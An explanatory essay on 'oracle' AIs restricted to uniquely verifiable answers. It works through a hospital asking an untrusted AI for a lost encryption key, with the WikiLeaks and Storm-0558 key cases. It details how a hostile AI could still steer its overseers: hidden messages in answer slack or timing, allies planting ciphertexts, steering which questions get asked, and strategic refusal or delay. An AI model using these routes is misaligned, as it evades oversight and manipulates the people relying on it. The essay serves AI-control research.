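# Correct, Verified Answers That Still Serve an Untrusted AI

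## An untrusted AI and a question with one right answer

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI restricted to answering questions. The restriction is meant to let people get useful work out of a very capable system without letting it act in the world. But answers have effects too, and an AI with its own aims could choose answers that serve them. One way to limit that choice is to ask only questions that have exactly one right answer, which a simple program can check. A hostile AI cannot slip anything extra into such an answer, but it is less obvious whether the AI can still gain by giving it.

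Suppose a hospital has lost the 128-bit key that its own staff used to encrypt a backup some years ago. The hospital still has a fingerprint, or hash, of the original file. A fingerprint is a number of fixed length (here 256 bits) that a standard function computes from a file's contents, and it changes completely if one character of the file changes. The hospital asks an untrusted AI for the key. "Untrusted" means that the AI's aims are unknown or hostile, and that its users assume it is far more capable than they are.

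The request is for a string of exactly 128 bits that decrypts this archive into a file with this fingerprint. A small trusted program, the verifier, decrypts the archive with the AI's proposed key, computes the fingerprint of the result and accepts the key only if that fingerprint matches the stored one. The key is a unique answer if no other string would pass. Any outcome without an accepted answer counts as a refusal, whether the AI sent a wrong key, something of the wrong length or nothing. This includes both an AI that could not find the key and one that found it and withheld it, because the hospital cannot tell the two cases apart.

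Checking a key takes only one decryption and one fingerprint, but finding it is hard because there are 2^128 candidates, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a trillion every second would need around 10^19 years to try them all. The AI might do much better by finding a weakness in the cipher or working out how the staff generated their keys. It might also fail, if the cipher is sound and the staff were careful. The verifier works the same way in all these cases because it tests only the key, not how the AI found it.

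### Why a correct answer can still carry a threat

For most questions, checking that an answer is correct is not enough to make it safe. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, illustrates this with a genie that is far cleverer than all human scientists together, hates its owner and wants to destroy civilization. The genie is kept in a bottle and can speak only through a filter that the owner controls. Suppose the owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and sets the filter to block everything except valid proofs. The genie can still send a valid proof that also encodes a threat, or some other message that tricks the reader into giving the genie more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI.

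But a theorem has many valid proofs, and the genie can pick the one that suits it. The proofs can differ in length, notation, the order of the steps and needless detours. A commenter on Christiano's post warned that the genie could give correct information but use the "degrees of freedom besides correctness" against the reader. A later essay, *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment*, calls this freedom slack. In its example, someone asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that it sorts correctly, and the AI returns a program that sorts the list but also starts a nuclear war.

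In Christiano's remedy, the genie gives its proof to the filter, which checks it and reports to the owner only whether the check succeeded. The owner receives a single bit and can think through both possible values in advance. The filter also has to control timing, since the genie could otherwise send a message by choosing when to answer. It therefore accepts proofs only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten.

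The owner can recover a whole proof from a series of yes-or-no answers. The owner asks a first genie for a proof of length 1, a second for a proof of length 2, and continues until some genie succeeds. Then the owner asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0, or failing that with 1, and finds the remaining digits the same way. This takes about two questions per digit. A faster version needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. The owner first finds the length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, which takes about 40 questions because 2^40 is roughly a trillion. Next the owner adds random conditions to the request, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs. If a million valid proofs exist, one condition leaves about half a million, and twenty leave about one. Finding the right number of conditions takes another 40 questions or so. For the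 last question the filter has to let a whole message through, which is acceptable because (with a little care over the odds) only one message can pass.

The weak point of the search is that a genie can say no when it could have said yes. Christiano's scheme, which he later withdrew, relied on rewards and punishments to prevent this. Without them, the genies can steer the search. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that they could all settle on, say, the first proof in alphabetical order that contains some harmful message, and answer no to every question that would lead elsewhere. The search would then end in a "unique" answer that the genies had picked. The same participant suggested that one way to avoid this is to ask only questions that have a unique answer to begin with.

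The hospital's question has only one right answer. Nobody has to narrow many valid keys down to one, so there is no series of earlier answers that the AI could use to choose the key.

### The right answer or nothing

To derive the result, let S be the set of strings that the verifier accepts, and put a gate between the AI and the hospital. At a time fixed in advance, say noon tomorrow, the gate releases the AI's string if the verifier has accepted it. Otherwise it releases a standard notice of refusal. Whatever the AI does before noon, the hospital receives either a member of S or the notice. If S has n members, the AI chooses among n + 1 outcomes, so it has at most log₂(n + 1) bits of influence over the output.

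For a proof with 1,000 digits that could each take either of two values without making the proof invalid, that comes to about 1,000 bits, enough for a sentence or two of English. For the hospital, n is 1, so the AI can only choose between giving the right key and giving nothing, which is one bit. If it can't find the key, it can only give nothing, which is zero bits.

A 128-bit message gives the AI one bit of influence because the staff (or their software) settled those 128 bits when they made the backup. The AI can only choose whether to pass them on, since altering any of them would turn its answer into a refusal.

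The derivation depends on the gate being strict. If the gate released the key as soon as it arrived, the AI could encode a message in the delay. A day has 1,440 minutes, so with refusal there would be 1,441 distinguishable outcomes, or about 10.5 bits. The AI could also encode a message in the number of wrong keys it submits before the right one, if anyone can see that number, or in any explanation it attaches. An explanation would give the AI back all the freedom that the unique answer took away. So the gate discards everything except the accepted string and gives no reasons when it reports a refusal.

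The derivation also assumes that the verifier works. One participant in the discussion under Christiano's post argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no filter complex enough to be useful could be secure. Others replied that this confuses finding proofs with checking them. Gödel's theorem implies that a search for a proof or disproof will fail for some statements, but checking a given proof is a nearly trivial computation. Bugs are a more ordinary worry. Participants arrived at a rate of about one error per 10,000 lines for very good code, and a program that decrypts, hashes and compares can be much shorter than that. Unlike a proof checker, the hospital's verifier takes only a 128-bit string from the AI, which leaves very little room for an attack on the program.

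A different failure would be an AI that bypasses the gate altogether, for instance by exploiting a hardware fault to change another program's memory on the same machine. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* treats this as a security engineering problem, extremely hard but of a familiar type. It is reasonable to set that problem aside here, because if the AI can bypass the gate, it hardly matters whether the question has only one right answer.

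### When a key really is unique

The argument so far rests on the assumption that only one key passes. That is usually true, but it depends on what the hospital checks the key against and who made the archive.

Suppose first that the hospital had no fingerprint and accepted any key that produced readable text. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, worked out how much encrypted text one needs before only a single solution makes sense. He called this length the unicity distance, and for a typical cipher it is approximately

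U = H(K) / D

where H(K) measures the size of the key space (128 bits, if all 2^128 keys are equally likely) and D is the redundancy of the language per letter. Redundancy is the gap between what letters could carry and what they do carry. A letter from a 26-letter alphabet could carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a letter of it carries only 1.5 bits or less. The textbook chapter *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems* puts the difference at 3.2 to 3.7 bits. With the lower figure, a 128-bit key gives 128 / 3.2 = 40 letters.

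Decrypting with a wrong key gives more or less random letters, and the chance that N random letters form sensible English is about 2^(−3.2N). With 30 letters, the 2^128 possible keys would produce about 2^32 (four billion) false but readable messages, and an AI could choose any of them. At 40 letters, the expected number of false messages falls to about one. At 50, it is 2^(−32), or about one in four billion.

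These figures are rough. Shannon put the redundancy of English at 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or about 2.3 bits, which would move the threshold from 40 letters to 55. His practical advice allows for this: trust a solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and be highly suspicious of it if the text is about the same length or shorter. A hospital backup is millions of times longer. But length doesn't always help. If someone removes all of a message's redundancy before encrypting it, the cipher can become what Shannon called ideal, and then no amount of text singles out one solution. Backups are commonly compressed before encryption, which removes some of their redundancy.

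The fingerprint removes the dependence on language. A file decrypted with a wrong key is in effect random, and a random file has one chance in 2^256 of matching a given 256-bit fingerprint. Cryptographers often treat hash functions as random to simplify their proofs, as *A blueprint for constructing 3-pass AKE protocols under commitment-based models* (2026) does. There are 2^128 wrong keys, so the expected number that match by chance is 2^128 × 2^(−256) = 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39), and the hospital can treat its key as unique.

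This is a count of how many false keys exist, which is the right measure for an untrusted AI. Collision resistance, the usual requirement on a hash function, is weaker. It means only that two inputs with the same hash are *hard to find*, and what is hard for people may not be hard for a system assumed to be far more capable. The difference would matter if the staff had used a one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the file, because every file of the right length then corresponds to some key. For a one-megabyte file, around 2^(8,000,000 − 256) different keys would lead to files with the correct fingerprint, and the hospital's only protection against a forged backup would be the difficulty of finding one of those keys.

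Uniqueness can also fail when the same answer can be written in several ways. The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher from the 1970s, writes its keys as 64 bits but ignores eight of them, so 256 different strings work as the same key. A verifier that accepted all of them would let the AI choose those eight bits freely. Accepting only one standard form, such as the one in which the eight ignored bits are zero, prevents this.

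The more serious exception is an archive deliberately built to have two keys. The counting above treats the result of a wrong key as random, which is fair only if whoever made the ciphertext wasn't aiming at a second key. Much modern encryption is "authenticated", meaning that it has a built-in check to reject altered ciphertexts, but this check often doesn't tie a ciphertext to a single key. In *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment*, Albertini, Duong and colleagues (2022) built a tool for AES-GCM, a widely used scheme, that produces ciphertexts which open into a different valid file under each of two keys. It works for PDF documents, Windows programs and DICOM, the standard format for medical images.

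This is possible because the built-in check is designed to stop people who don't know the key, whereas the maker of a ciphertext can know as many keys as they like. Passing the check under two keys places two conditions on the ciphertext, and the maker can adjust enough of it to meet both. Many file formats make this easier because the software that reads them skips sections it can't interpret, so the maker can hide one file's contents in the sections of the other that the software skips.

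Key commitment rules this out. Bozhko's *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* says an encryption scheme has key commitment if it is hard to find two different keys that lead to the same ciphertext. Some schemes, such as Ascon, have this property, but designers did not generally aim for it, and its absence has caused trouble in ordinary products. In December 2025, the AWS security bulletin *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* announced that Amazon's software for encrypting stored files lacked key commitment in six programming languages. When customers kept the encrypted key in a separate file, an attacker might have been able to replace it with a different one. Amazon's fix binds the key to the ciphertext.

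Two things protect the hospital here. Its own staff made the archive before the AI was involved, and they had no motive to give it a second key. The fingerprint also comes from the original file, so even if the archive opened under two keys into two different files, only one of them would match. A hospital that relied only on the archive's built-in check would lack this second protection and would need to ask where the archive came from. If the AI or someone working with it had supplied the archive, the question might have two right answers, and the AI would know both.

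### Correctness as a definition of safety

With a strict gate and a unique key, the hospital never receives a false answer. On some definitions, that is enough to make the system safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, call a system safe if it makes no false claims, so that on every instance of a task it either answers correctly or abstains. They define trust as the assumption that the system is safe. Their main theorem is that, for tasks such as determining whether a program always halts, a safe and trusted system can't solve every problem that people can.

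The proof uses a program that asks the system whether the program itself always halts, and runs forever if the answer is yes. A system that never errs cannot answer yes. So the program does halt, and anyone who accepts that the system is safe can prove this, but the system itself has to abstain. A system that is never wrong must therefore sometimes abstain, so a refusal is weak evidence of bad intent, even from a system that is otherwise very capable.

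More important for the hospital, the definition sets no requirements for the AI's motives. Even the most hostile AI imaginable would satisfy it when placed behind the gate, because the gate turns every wrong answer into an abstention. The definition also doesn't limit which questions the system abstains from. An AI that gave correct keys only when the opened archive would serve its own ends, and abstained the rest of the time, would be perfectly safe under this definition. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that AI safety and trust have many facets beyond those in their definitions. The narrow definition is useful for their theorem, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to send the hospital's request.

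The AI still has one bit of choice, whether to supply the key or decline, and it can predict the consequences before choosing. If it supplies the key, the archive opens, and people and machines act on what is inside. These downstream effects are the same whoever supplied the key, but a capable AI may foresee them better than the hospital does, and may want them. Over many requests, it can also answer some and refuse others to bring about a result it prefers, which is called selective fulfilment. Each key that works also improves the AI's standing with the people who asked, and they may come to trust it with questions that no verifier can check.

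## What a correct key does once it is used

At noon the gate releases the key, and the hospital's staff open their backup, which holds, say, 40,000 patient records. They can now look up which drugs a patient once reacted badly to. They may also discover that a former colleague altered a chart after an operation went wrong. Doctors change treatments, and lawyers may get involved. All of this follows from the contents of the files, which the verifier processed in full but only to compute a fingerprint.

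People other than the staff may also have copies of the archive. Storage companies keep duplicates, contractors leave with old disks, and thieves sometimes copy encrypted files hoping to open them later. Anyone who has both a copy and the key can read the full set of patient records, and the hospital cannot control what they do next. The key is also easy to pass on, because its 128 bits fit into 32 characters, which someone could photograph or read out over the telephone.

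If the staff used the same key for the backups of other years, anyone who has it can now open those too. If they instead made each key from the hospital's name and the year by some simple recipe, a person who recognises the recipe in one key can work out all the others.

A signing key lets its holder produce digital signatures that other machines accept as genuine. Depending on the system, the holder can use these signatures to approve a software update, authorise a payment or issue an access token, which lets whoever has it into the system as a particular user. Machines that receive such a signature usually act on it immediately, without human approval.

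An archive can also contain programs. When the staff restore an old server from the backup, its software starts running again, with any security holes that have become public since. If a malicious program was on the server when it was backed up, it comes back too, and the fingerprint still matches because the program was part of the original. Restoring the server may also bring back the accounts of people who left years ago.

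Finding a correct key also shows that the cipher has a weakness or that the staff chose their key badly, because nobody can try 2^128 candidates. Anyone who hears that the key was found has reason to look again at other archives made the same way.

The size of these effects depends on who else holds the ciphertext and which machines accept the key. Two well-documented cases, neither involving an AI, show how much this can matter. In one, a journalist printed a passphrase, and in the other, a hacking group obtained a signing key.

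### The passphrase to the diplomatic cables

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, downloaded about 250,000 diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The figure comes from the English extradition judgment of January 2021, Baraitser's *The Government of the United States of America v Julian Paul Assange*. Its annex, *USA v Assange annex* (2021), summarises the evidence of Christian Grothoff, a computer science professor in Bern, who used public records to reconstruct what happened to the cables afterwards.

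In the summer of 2010 WikiLeaks put the cables on a website as an encrypted file and gave the passphrase to David Leigh, a journalist at the *Guardian*. According to *Leak at WikiLeaks* (Stöcker, 2011), Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, wrote the passphrase on a slip of paper but left out one word, which Leigh had to remember. Anyone who knew the exact web address could download the file, but it was useless without the passphrase. Grothoff testified that the passphrase was too long for any computer to have found in a reasonable time, and that people routinely send confidential material this way. Doctors, for example, exchange encrypted medical data over the internet.

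Newspapers began publishing selected cables on 28 November 2010, with the names of endangered informants blacked out. An attack that flooded the WikiLeaks site with requests was reported the next day. In December WikiLeaks asked its supporters to set up mirrors, which are copies of the site on other people's servers, and some of these included the encrypted file. Supporters also spread a collection of WikiLeaks material by BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces from one another instead of from a central copy.

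Accounts differ on how the encrypted file got into these collections. Stöcker reports that Assange had left it in a hidden folder, and that WikiLeaks' German spokesman unknowingly took it when he removed a set of data from the server. NDTV (2011) describes it as a mysterious extra file in an archive that WikiLeaks had posted. Grothoff thought someone had probably mirrored it by accident, as one of thousands of files, but he was not certain. In all of these accounts, many people ended up with the ciphertext of all the cables without knowing what it was.

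On 1 February 2011 Leigh published a book about WikiLeaks that printed the passphrase, including the word he had been asked to memorise. From then on, anyone who read the book and found the file on one of certain mirrors could decrypt it. For almost seven months, there was no public sign that anyone had done so. Then, on 25 August, the German weekly *Der Freitag* reported that both the file and its password were on the internet, without saying where. On the evening of 31 August a blogger, Nigel Parry, found the file on a mirror and announced that the passphrase was in the book. According to the *USA v Assange annex*, someone uploaded the decrypted cables within an hour of his announcement. At seven the next morning the US government used the passphrase from the book to obtain a copy. WikiLeaks published the full set on 2 September.

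A passphrase of fewer than 60 characters opened the whole collection. Grothoff counted 133,887 unclassified cables in it, and The Register's *All WikiLeaks' secret US cables are on BitTorrent in full* (2011) reported more than 100,000 classified ones.

The *Guardian* defended itself by saying that WikiLeaks had described the password as temporary and due for deletion within hours. This may have been an honest misunderstanding, because many passwords do work like that. An email server checks a password against its own records, so when the owner changes the password, the old one stops working everywhere. With an encrypted file, the reader's own computer turns the passphrase into a key and decrypts the file without consulting a server, and this will work the same way in fifty years. WikiLeaks could have encrypted the cables again with a new passphrase, but every copy of the first file would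 still have opened with the passphrase in the book.

Only destroying every copy of the file would have made the passphrase useless. The *Guardian* pointed out that WikiLeaks had had seven months to remove the files after the book came out. WikiLeaks could have deleted them from its own servers, but it had no control over the mirrors or BitTorrent users' hard drives. A public warning could have made matters worse by telling people what they had. Grothoff concluded that WikiLeaks could only distract people and stall for time. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published* (2011) stated the general rule that the password has to stay secret as long as a single copy of the file exists anywhere.

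Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, also asked whether WikiLeaks had used the same passphrase for its "insurance" file, another large encrypted archive it had released. If it had, the passphrase in the book would have opened that file too. WikiLeaks denied it, and readers who tried the passphrase on the insurance file reported that it didn't work. But when any key becomes public, many people will try it on the owner's other files, because that is the obvious thing to do.

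It is hard to say how much harm the passphrase did. The US government alleged that WikiLeaks publications had put hundreds of people at risk, that some had been relocated by the government, and that others had since been arrested or disappeared. It acknowledged that it could not prove WikiLeaks had caused the disappearances. As Baraitser sets out, these allegations also cover the earlier releases of military reports from Afghanistan and Iraq, so all the alleged harm cannot be attributed to the cables, let alone to the passphrase.

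A verifier holding a fingerprint of the cables would have accepted the passphrase on any day of that year. In the summer of 2010, using the passphrase let one newspaper read the cables, but in September 2011 it let everyone read them. The verifier could not have detected this difference, because the passphrase and the file were the same on both dates.

### The signing key in the Storm-0558 intrusion

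The second case shows what a key can do when machines treat it as a source of authority. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email in accounts hosted by Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with the People's Republic of China and engaged in espionage.

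The group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group could use it to make its own access tokens, which Microsoft's mail service accepted because the signatures were correct, so the group did not need anyone's password. The intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals worldwide. Microsoft counted 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. The group had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

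Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it had been replacing keys of this kind by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process led to a major outage. The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens, which Microsoft did not know about, let it work for company and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to essentially any account on the service, anywhere in the world.

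So the company that made the key was wrong about what it opened. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding in advance whether a correct key would be safe to receive. The hospital can check that none of the systems it knows about still uses the old key. But that check would miss systems it has forgotten and those that accept the key because of a bug, and a far more capable AI might know about them.

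Microsoft could cancel the signing key, unlike the passphrase in the book, because every token had to pass through Microsoft's own systems. On 24 June, it made those systems stop accepting the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the group almost immediately began sending fraudulent emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that the cancellation had worked. But Microsoft could not take back the emails the group had already downloaded, just as no one could take back the cables on BitTorrent.

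Cancelling a key also requires someone to notice the intrusion. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, detected this one on 15 June, helped by an alert that its staff had written to monitor an access log. Only customers who paid for a premium service could see that log. Even then, the activity could have passed for normal. Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into someone's device, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. The tokens had valid signatures, so checking signatures could not have exposed them.

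Microsoft has never established how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from theft by an insider when the key was created to the use of a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography. Nine months later the investigation was still going on. The quantum hypothesis is the closest to the case of an untrusted AI, because it would mean someone calculated the key instead of stealing it. Which hypothesis is right makes no difference to the people whose email the group read.

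Suppose a request for such a key went through the gate. A signing key has a public counterpart, which anyone can use to check signatures. A verifier could sign a random test message with the AI's proposed key and accept the key if the public counterpart confirms the signature. If the key has only one accepted written form, the answer is unique, so the AI would have at most one bit of influence over the output. But that key could open essentially any mailbox on one of the world's largest email services, and the verifier would report only that a test signature was valid.

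### Who wrote the ciphertext

In both cases, the people who wrote the protected material were not trying to harm whoever later held the key. US diplomats wrote the cables to inform their government, and Microsoft's customers wrote their emails to one another. With an untrusted AI, the user cannot always assume this.

A key is uniquely correct only for a particular ciphertext. Suppose an ally of the AI (a person, another AI or an earlier copy of the same AI) writes a message designed to manipulate the hospital's director. The ally picks a random 128-bit key, encrypts the message with it, and computes the message's fingerprint. The ally then gets the ciphertext and fingerprint to the hospital, perhaps labelled as a lost backup from a closed clinic. When the hospital asks for the key, the AI supplies the only one that passes the verifier, and the director reads the message.

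Nothing in this story breaks the gate's rules. The hospital already had the message in encrypted form before it asked anything, and the 128 bits that passed through the gate only made it readable.

The measures that protect against an archive with two keys do not help here. Key commitment rules out a second key, but the ally needs only one. The fingerprint guarantees that the hospital gets the original file, which is what the ally wants if the ally wrote it.

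The earlier formula for the AI's influence, log₂(n + 1) bits for n acceptable answers, applies to a fixed question. If the AI or its allies can cause any one of Q questions to be asked, each with a single right answer, they choose among up to Q answers and a refusal, so their influence can be as high as log₂(Q + 1) bits. With a fixed question, Q is 1 and the result is one bit, as before. But an ally who can write a one-megabyte archive has 2^8,000,000 possible archives to choose from, so the influence is about eight million bits, however strict the gate is.

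The same thing can happen without any encryption. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, so the request "find the smaller of the two prime factors of this number" has a unique answer, which a verifier can check with a simple division and a standard test that both factors are prime. But whoever made the number also chose its factors, and can put a message in one of them. Adding 24 bits of any value to the end of a 125-character message (1,000 bits) gives about 16.8 million 1,024-bit numbers that begin with the message. Roughly one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, so more than 20,000 of these should be prime, and a computer will usually find one within a few thousand tries. The number's maker can then multiply that prime by a larger one and publish the product. Anyone who asks an AI for the smaller factor will receive the message, followed by a few meaningless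 characters, as the only correct answer to a question in pure mathematics. Nobody would have chosen the factors if the number were instead the first 600 digits of π.

An ally needs to write only part of the archive. A hospital backup includes emails from outside, documents uploaded by patients and software from dozens of suppliers. Anyone who emailed the hospital in time for the backup wrote a small part of what was encrypted. Even if the staff made the archive honestly and kept the fingerprint safe, decrypting it with the key will still release that email along with everything else.

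Even when the ciphertexts are honest, the AI can also gain influence by helping to choose which one the hospital asks about. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 old archives, all made by its own staff, and the AI recommends number 614 as the one most worth recovering. The hospital then sends a strict request for the key to number 614 and gets the one right answer. By the formula above, the AI had about ten bits of influence instead of one. Ten bits are too few to write a letter to the director, but they may be enough to select the one archive in a thousand that will get the director dismissed.

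The AI can influence the question much less directly than by recommending it. It may have compiled the inventory of old archives, or written a report last year that made one of them look important. If the questions are theorems to prove, it may have suggested the research programme that leads to them. In each case, the important number is how many different questions the AI could have caused people to ask, and they may find this very hard to estimate.

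The hospital in the original example is in a good position. Its archive is older than the AI, so the AI could not have written anything in it, and the hospital needs this particular backup for its own reasons, so the AI could not have steered anyone towards it. The archive still contains emails from outsiders, but to exploit this, the senders would have had to foresee that the hospital would lose the key and ask an AI to find it. Even so, a correct key does not guarantee that the contents are harmless.

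### Harm that nobody selected

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* briefly concedes that an ordinary solution could be disastrous even if a search procedure left the genie no influence over it. Christiano's example was that "maybe almost all cancer cures also wipe out humanity", in which case a reader who followed the paper's approach would cause a catastrophe without any help from the genie.

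Removing the AI's choice of solution protects the user most when harmful solutions are rare. Suppose that a problem has a million solutions and that ten of them are harmful. A hostile AI that can choose freely will pick one of the ten, so the user is certain to be harmed. Drawing the solution at random reduces the risk to 1 in 100,000. If 990,000 of the solutions are harmful, a random draw is still harmful 99% of the time, so removing the AI's choice gives the user almost no protection.

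Whether a problem is of the first or the second kind depends on how well the request describes what the user wants. Many poisons kill cancer cells in a laboratory dish, so most molecules that meet a request for one that does this will be poisons. Asking for the lightest such molecule, with a rule for breaking ties, would make the answer unique and remove the AI's choice, but it wouldn't make that molecule a medicine. The request doesn't require the molecule to spare healthy cells, and a verifier can only test for what is in the request.

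With a key, there is no range of solutions to choose from, and the hospital's request to open this archive describes exactly what it wants. Whether opening the archive does harm was determined when the staff made the backup and other people copied it. The diplomatic cables are a real example. The passphrase opened a file whose contents could put people in danger, although nobody chose the passphrase for the damage it could do and the diplomats did not write the cables to endanger their informants.

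Much of the risk would be the same if no AI were involved. If a member of staff had found the key on a note, the hospital would have faced the same patient records, the same old malware and the same copies in the hands of strangers. It can manage this risk as it would for any other sensitive file, for instance by opening the archive on a computer with no network connection and keeping the key away from anyone who might hold a copy of the archive.

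Unlike a note in a drawer, an AI that has found the key can also use it, since it needed the ciphertext to find the key. It can read all 40,000 records before noon, while the staff are waiting to learn whether they will get an answer. It may also know which strangers have copies and which forgotten systems accept the same key. When the AI decides whether to reply, it has all this information, which the hospital lacks when it decides whether to send the request.

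The table lists the effects discussed above. For each one, the verifier gives the same result as it would for a key with no further consequences.

| Effect of a correct answer | Who acts | Can anyone undo it? | Does the verifier detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who asked can read the text | The reader, and anyone the reader tells | No, although the reader can keep it confidential | It confirms that the text matches the fingerprint, but does not assess what the text means |
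| Other holders of the ciphertext can read it too | Anyone with both a copy and the key | No, as the 2011 cables showed | No |
| The key, or the recipe behind it, opens other archives and systems | Whoever tries it elsewhere | For live systems, by changing the key; for copied files, no | No |
| The key gives its holder authority to sign or to issue access tokens | The holder, and the machines that accept the signatures | The owner can cancel the key, as Microsoft did, but cannot recover data already taken | No |
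| A program in the archive runs | The machine on which someone opens or restores it | Sometimes, depending on what the program did before anyone stopped it | No, because it compares the file with the fingerprint and does not judge what the program will do |
| People learn that such a key can be found | Owners of similar archives, and attackers | No, but owners can replace their encryption for new files | No |
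| The text is a message from the AI or its ally | The author, in advance, and then the reader | No | No, the message passes as the correct original |
| The answer is harmful although nobody picked it for harm | Whoever uses it | Depends on the use | Only if the request includes a test for that harm |

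## Choosing which requests to answer

Once the hospital has sent a request, the AI can only decide whether the effects of opening the archive happen. But people rarely ask just one question, and what they ask next usually depends on earlier answers. An AI that can predict their reactions could withhold answers it has found, so that they ask something else and end up with a plan it prefers. This strategic non-cooperation works even if every answer that arrives is correct.

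### Three archives and one key

Suppose the hospital wants a new way to schedule its operating theatres. Years ago its staff worked out three complete designs and encrypted each in a separate archive, but the keys are lost. In design A, nurses plan the week themselves with a simple program. Design B uses a product from an outside company. Design C leaves the schedule to an AI, which would need daily access to staff rotas and patient records. The team in charge prefers A to B and B to C, and has money for only one.

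The team asks the untrusted AI for the key to A, and at noon the gate reports a refusal. The next day the team asks for B and gets another refusal. On the third day it asks for C, and the key arrives. The team opens the archive, finds the design it remembered and starts building.

The AI could have opened all three. The key to C was correct and unique, the hospital's staff wrote the archive before the AI existed, and the AI never recommended anything. Even so, the hospital ends up with the design it liked least and an AI in daily contact with its records.

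This procedure has four possible outcomes (A, B, C or nothing), so the AI has two bits of influence over which design the hospital builds. More generally, a team that tries m archives in order and stops at the first success lets the AI choose among m + 1 outcomes, which gives it log₂(m + 1) bits, the same as a single question with m right answers. Because the team would accept any of the three designs, the AI regained the freedom to choose that unique answers were supposed to remove.

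The AI can steer further if each result changes what the team asks next. Ten requests can produce 2^10 = 1,024 different patterns of answers and refusals. If every result leads to a different next question, the team could ask up to 1,023 different questions, although it will ask only ten of them. The AI can look through all the possible sequences, pick the ending it prefers, and answer or refuse at each step to reach it. It can withhold an answer it has found but can't supply one it hasn't, so if it can't find a certain key, it can't follow any sequence that needs that key. If the team fixes its list of questions in advance, refusals can't change later questions, although they still affect what the team has at the end.

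Delay is a milder form of refusal. The gate's fixed release time prevents it within a single request, but the team makes it possible again if they resend a refused request every day. The AI can then choose the day on which it supplies the key. Over a year, that gives 366 outcomes (including never), or about 8.5 bits for a single key. The AI could withhold the key to A until the hospital has signed the contract for C, then supply it once it no longer matters. To prevent this, the team would have to set one deadline per request and never ask again, even if the AI honestly needed one more day.

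### What an answer implies about the AI's interests

For any request, the AI can compare what it expects from answering with what it expects from refusing, counting everything it cares about, including effects on the world, any reward for answering and the influence on later requests. If the AI is free to refuse, it will answer only when answering suits it at least as well as refusing. So whenever a key arrives, the hospital learns that the AI saw no advantage in withholding it. This is true whatever the AI's aims are, and the verifier does not change it.

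What the arrival of a key means for the hospital depends on how its interests relate to the AI's. If they are exactly opposed, so that any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, a key arrives only when, by the AI's estimate, it leaves the hospital no better off than a refusal would. The hospital should therefore not ask such an AI at all.

But exact opposition is an extreme case. An AI that wants patients to recover will supply the key for the same reason the hospital asked for it. A hostile AI might also supply it to keep the hospital open, because the hospital pays for the AI's electricity. An AI that doesn't care what happens to old backups loses nothing by answering, and its answer is no sign of harm. An AI rewarded for each accepted answer may answer even though it mildly dislikes the consequences.

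A simple model covers the ground between these cases. Suppose the value of opening an archive varies from one archive to the next, for the hospital and for the AI, and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for each of them. The average value is μ for the hospital and zero for the AI, and the correlation between the two is ρ. If the AI answers only when the value to itself is positive, the hospital's average gain from an answered request is

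μ + 0.80ρ

where 0.80 is the average of the positive half of a standard normal distribution. Take μ = 0.5. With exactly opposed variations (ρ = −1), the hospital loses 0.3 on average each time it gets an answer. With ρ = −0.5 it still gains 0.1. Selection by an AI with conflicting interests always makes the answers worse than a random sample would be, but it doesn't always make them worse than having no answers.

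If the AI also receives a reward worth two standard deviations to it for each accepted answer, it refuses only the 2.3% of requests whose effects it dislikes more than it likes the reward, and the second term shrinks from 0.80ρ to about 0.055ρ. A large enough reward therefore removes nearly all of the selection from ordinary requests. The AI still refuses the few requests where it has most to lose, and if its interests conflict with the hospital's, those are also the requests where the hospital had most to gain.

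### How much the choice is worth

With n requests there are 2^n possible refusal patterns, or n bits, but this count doesn't measure how much the AI gains by choosing among them. To estimate the gain, suppose each of ten answers is worth an independent standard normal amount to the AI, compared with a refusal. If the AI had to answer every request, its total would average zero.

If the AI may refuse any number of requests, it gives the answers that have positive value to it and withholds the rest, about five of the ten. It then gains an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, standard deviations per request, for a total of about 4.0 over ten requests.

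If the AI may refuse only one of the ten requests, it withholds the answer with the lowest value to it. The lowest of ten standard normal values averages −1.54, so the AI gains about 1.5 by refusing. This is nearly 40% of the benefit of a completely free choice, even though the AI can choose from only 11 patterns of answers and refusals instead of 1,024. Further refusals would add less because the AI uses the first on the lowest-value answer.

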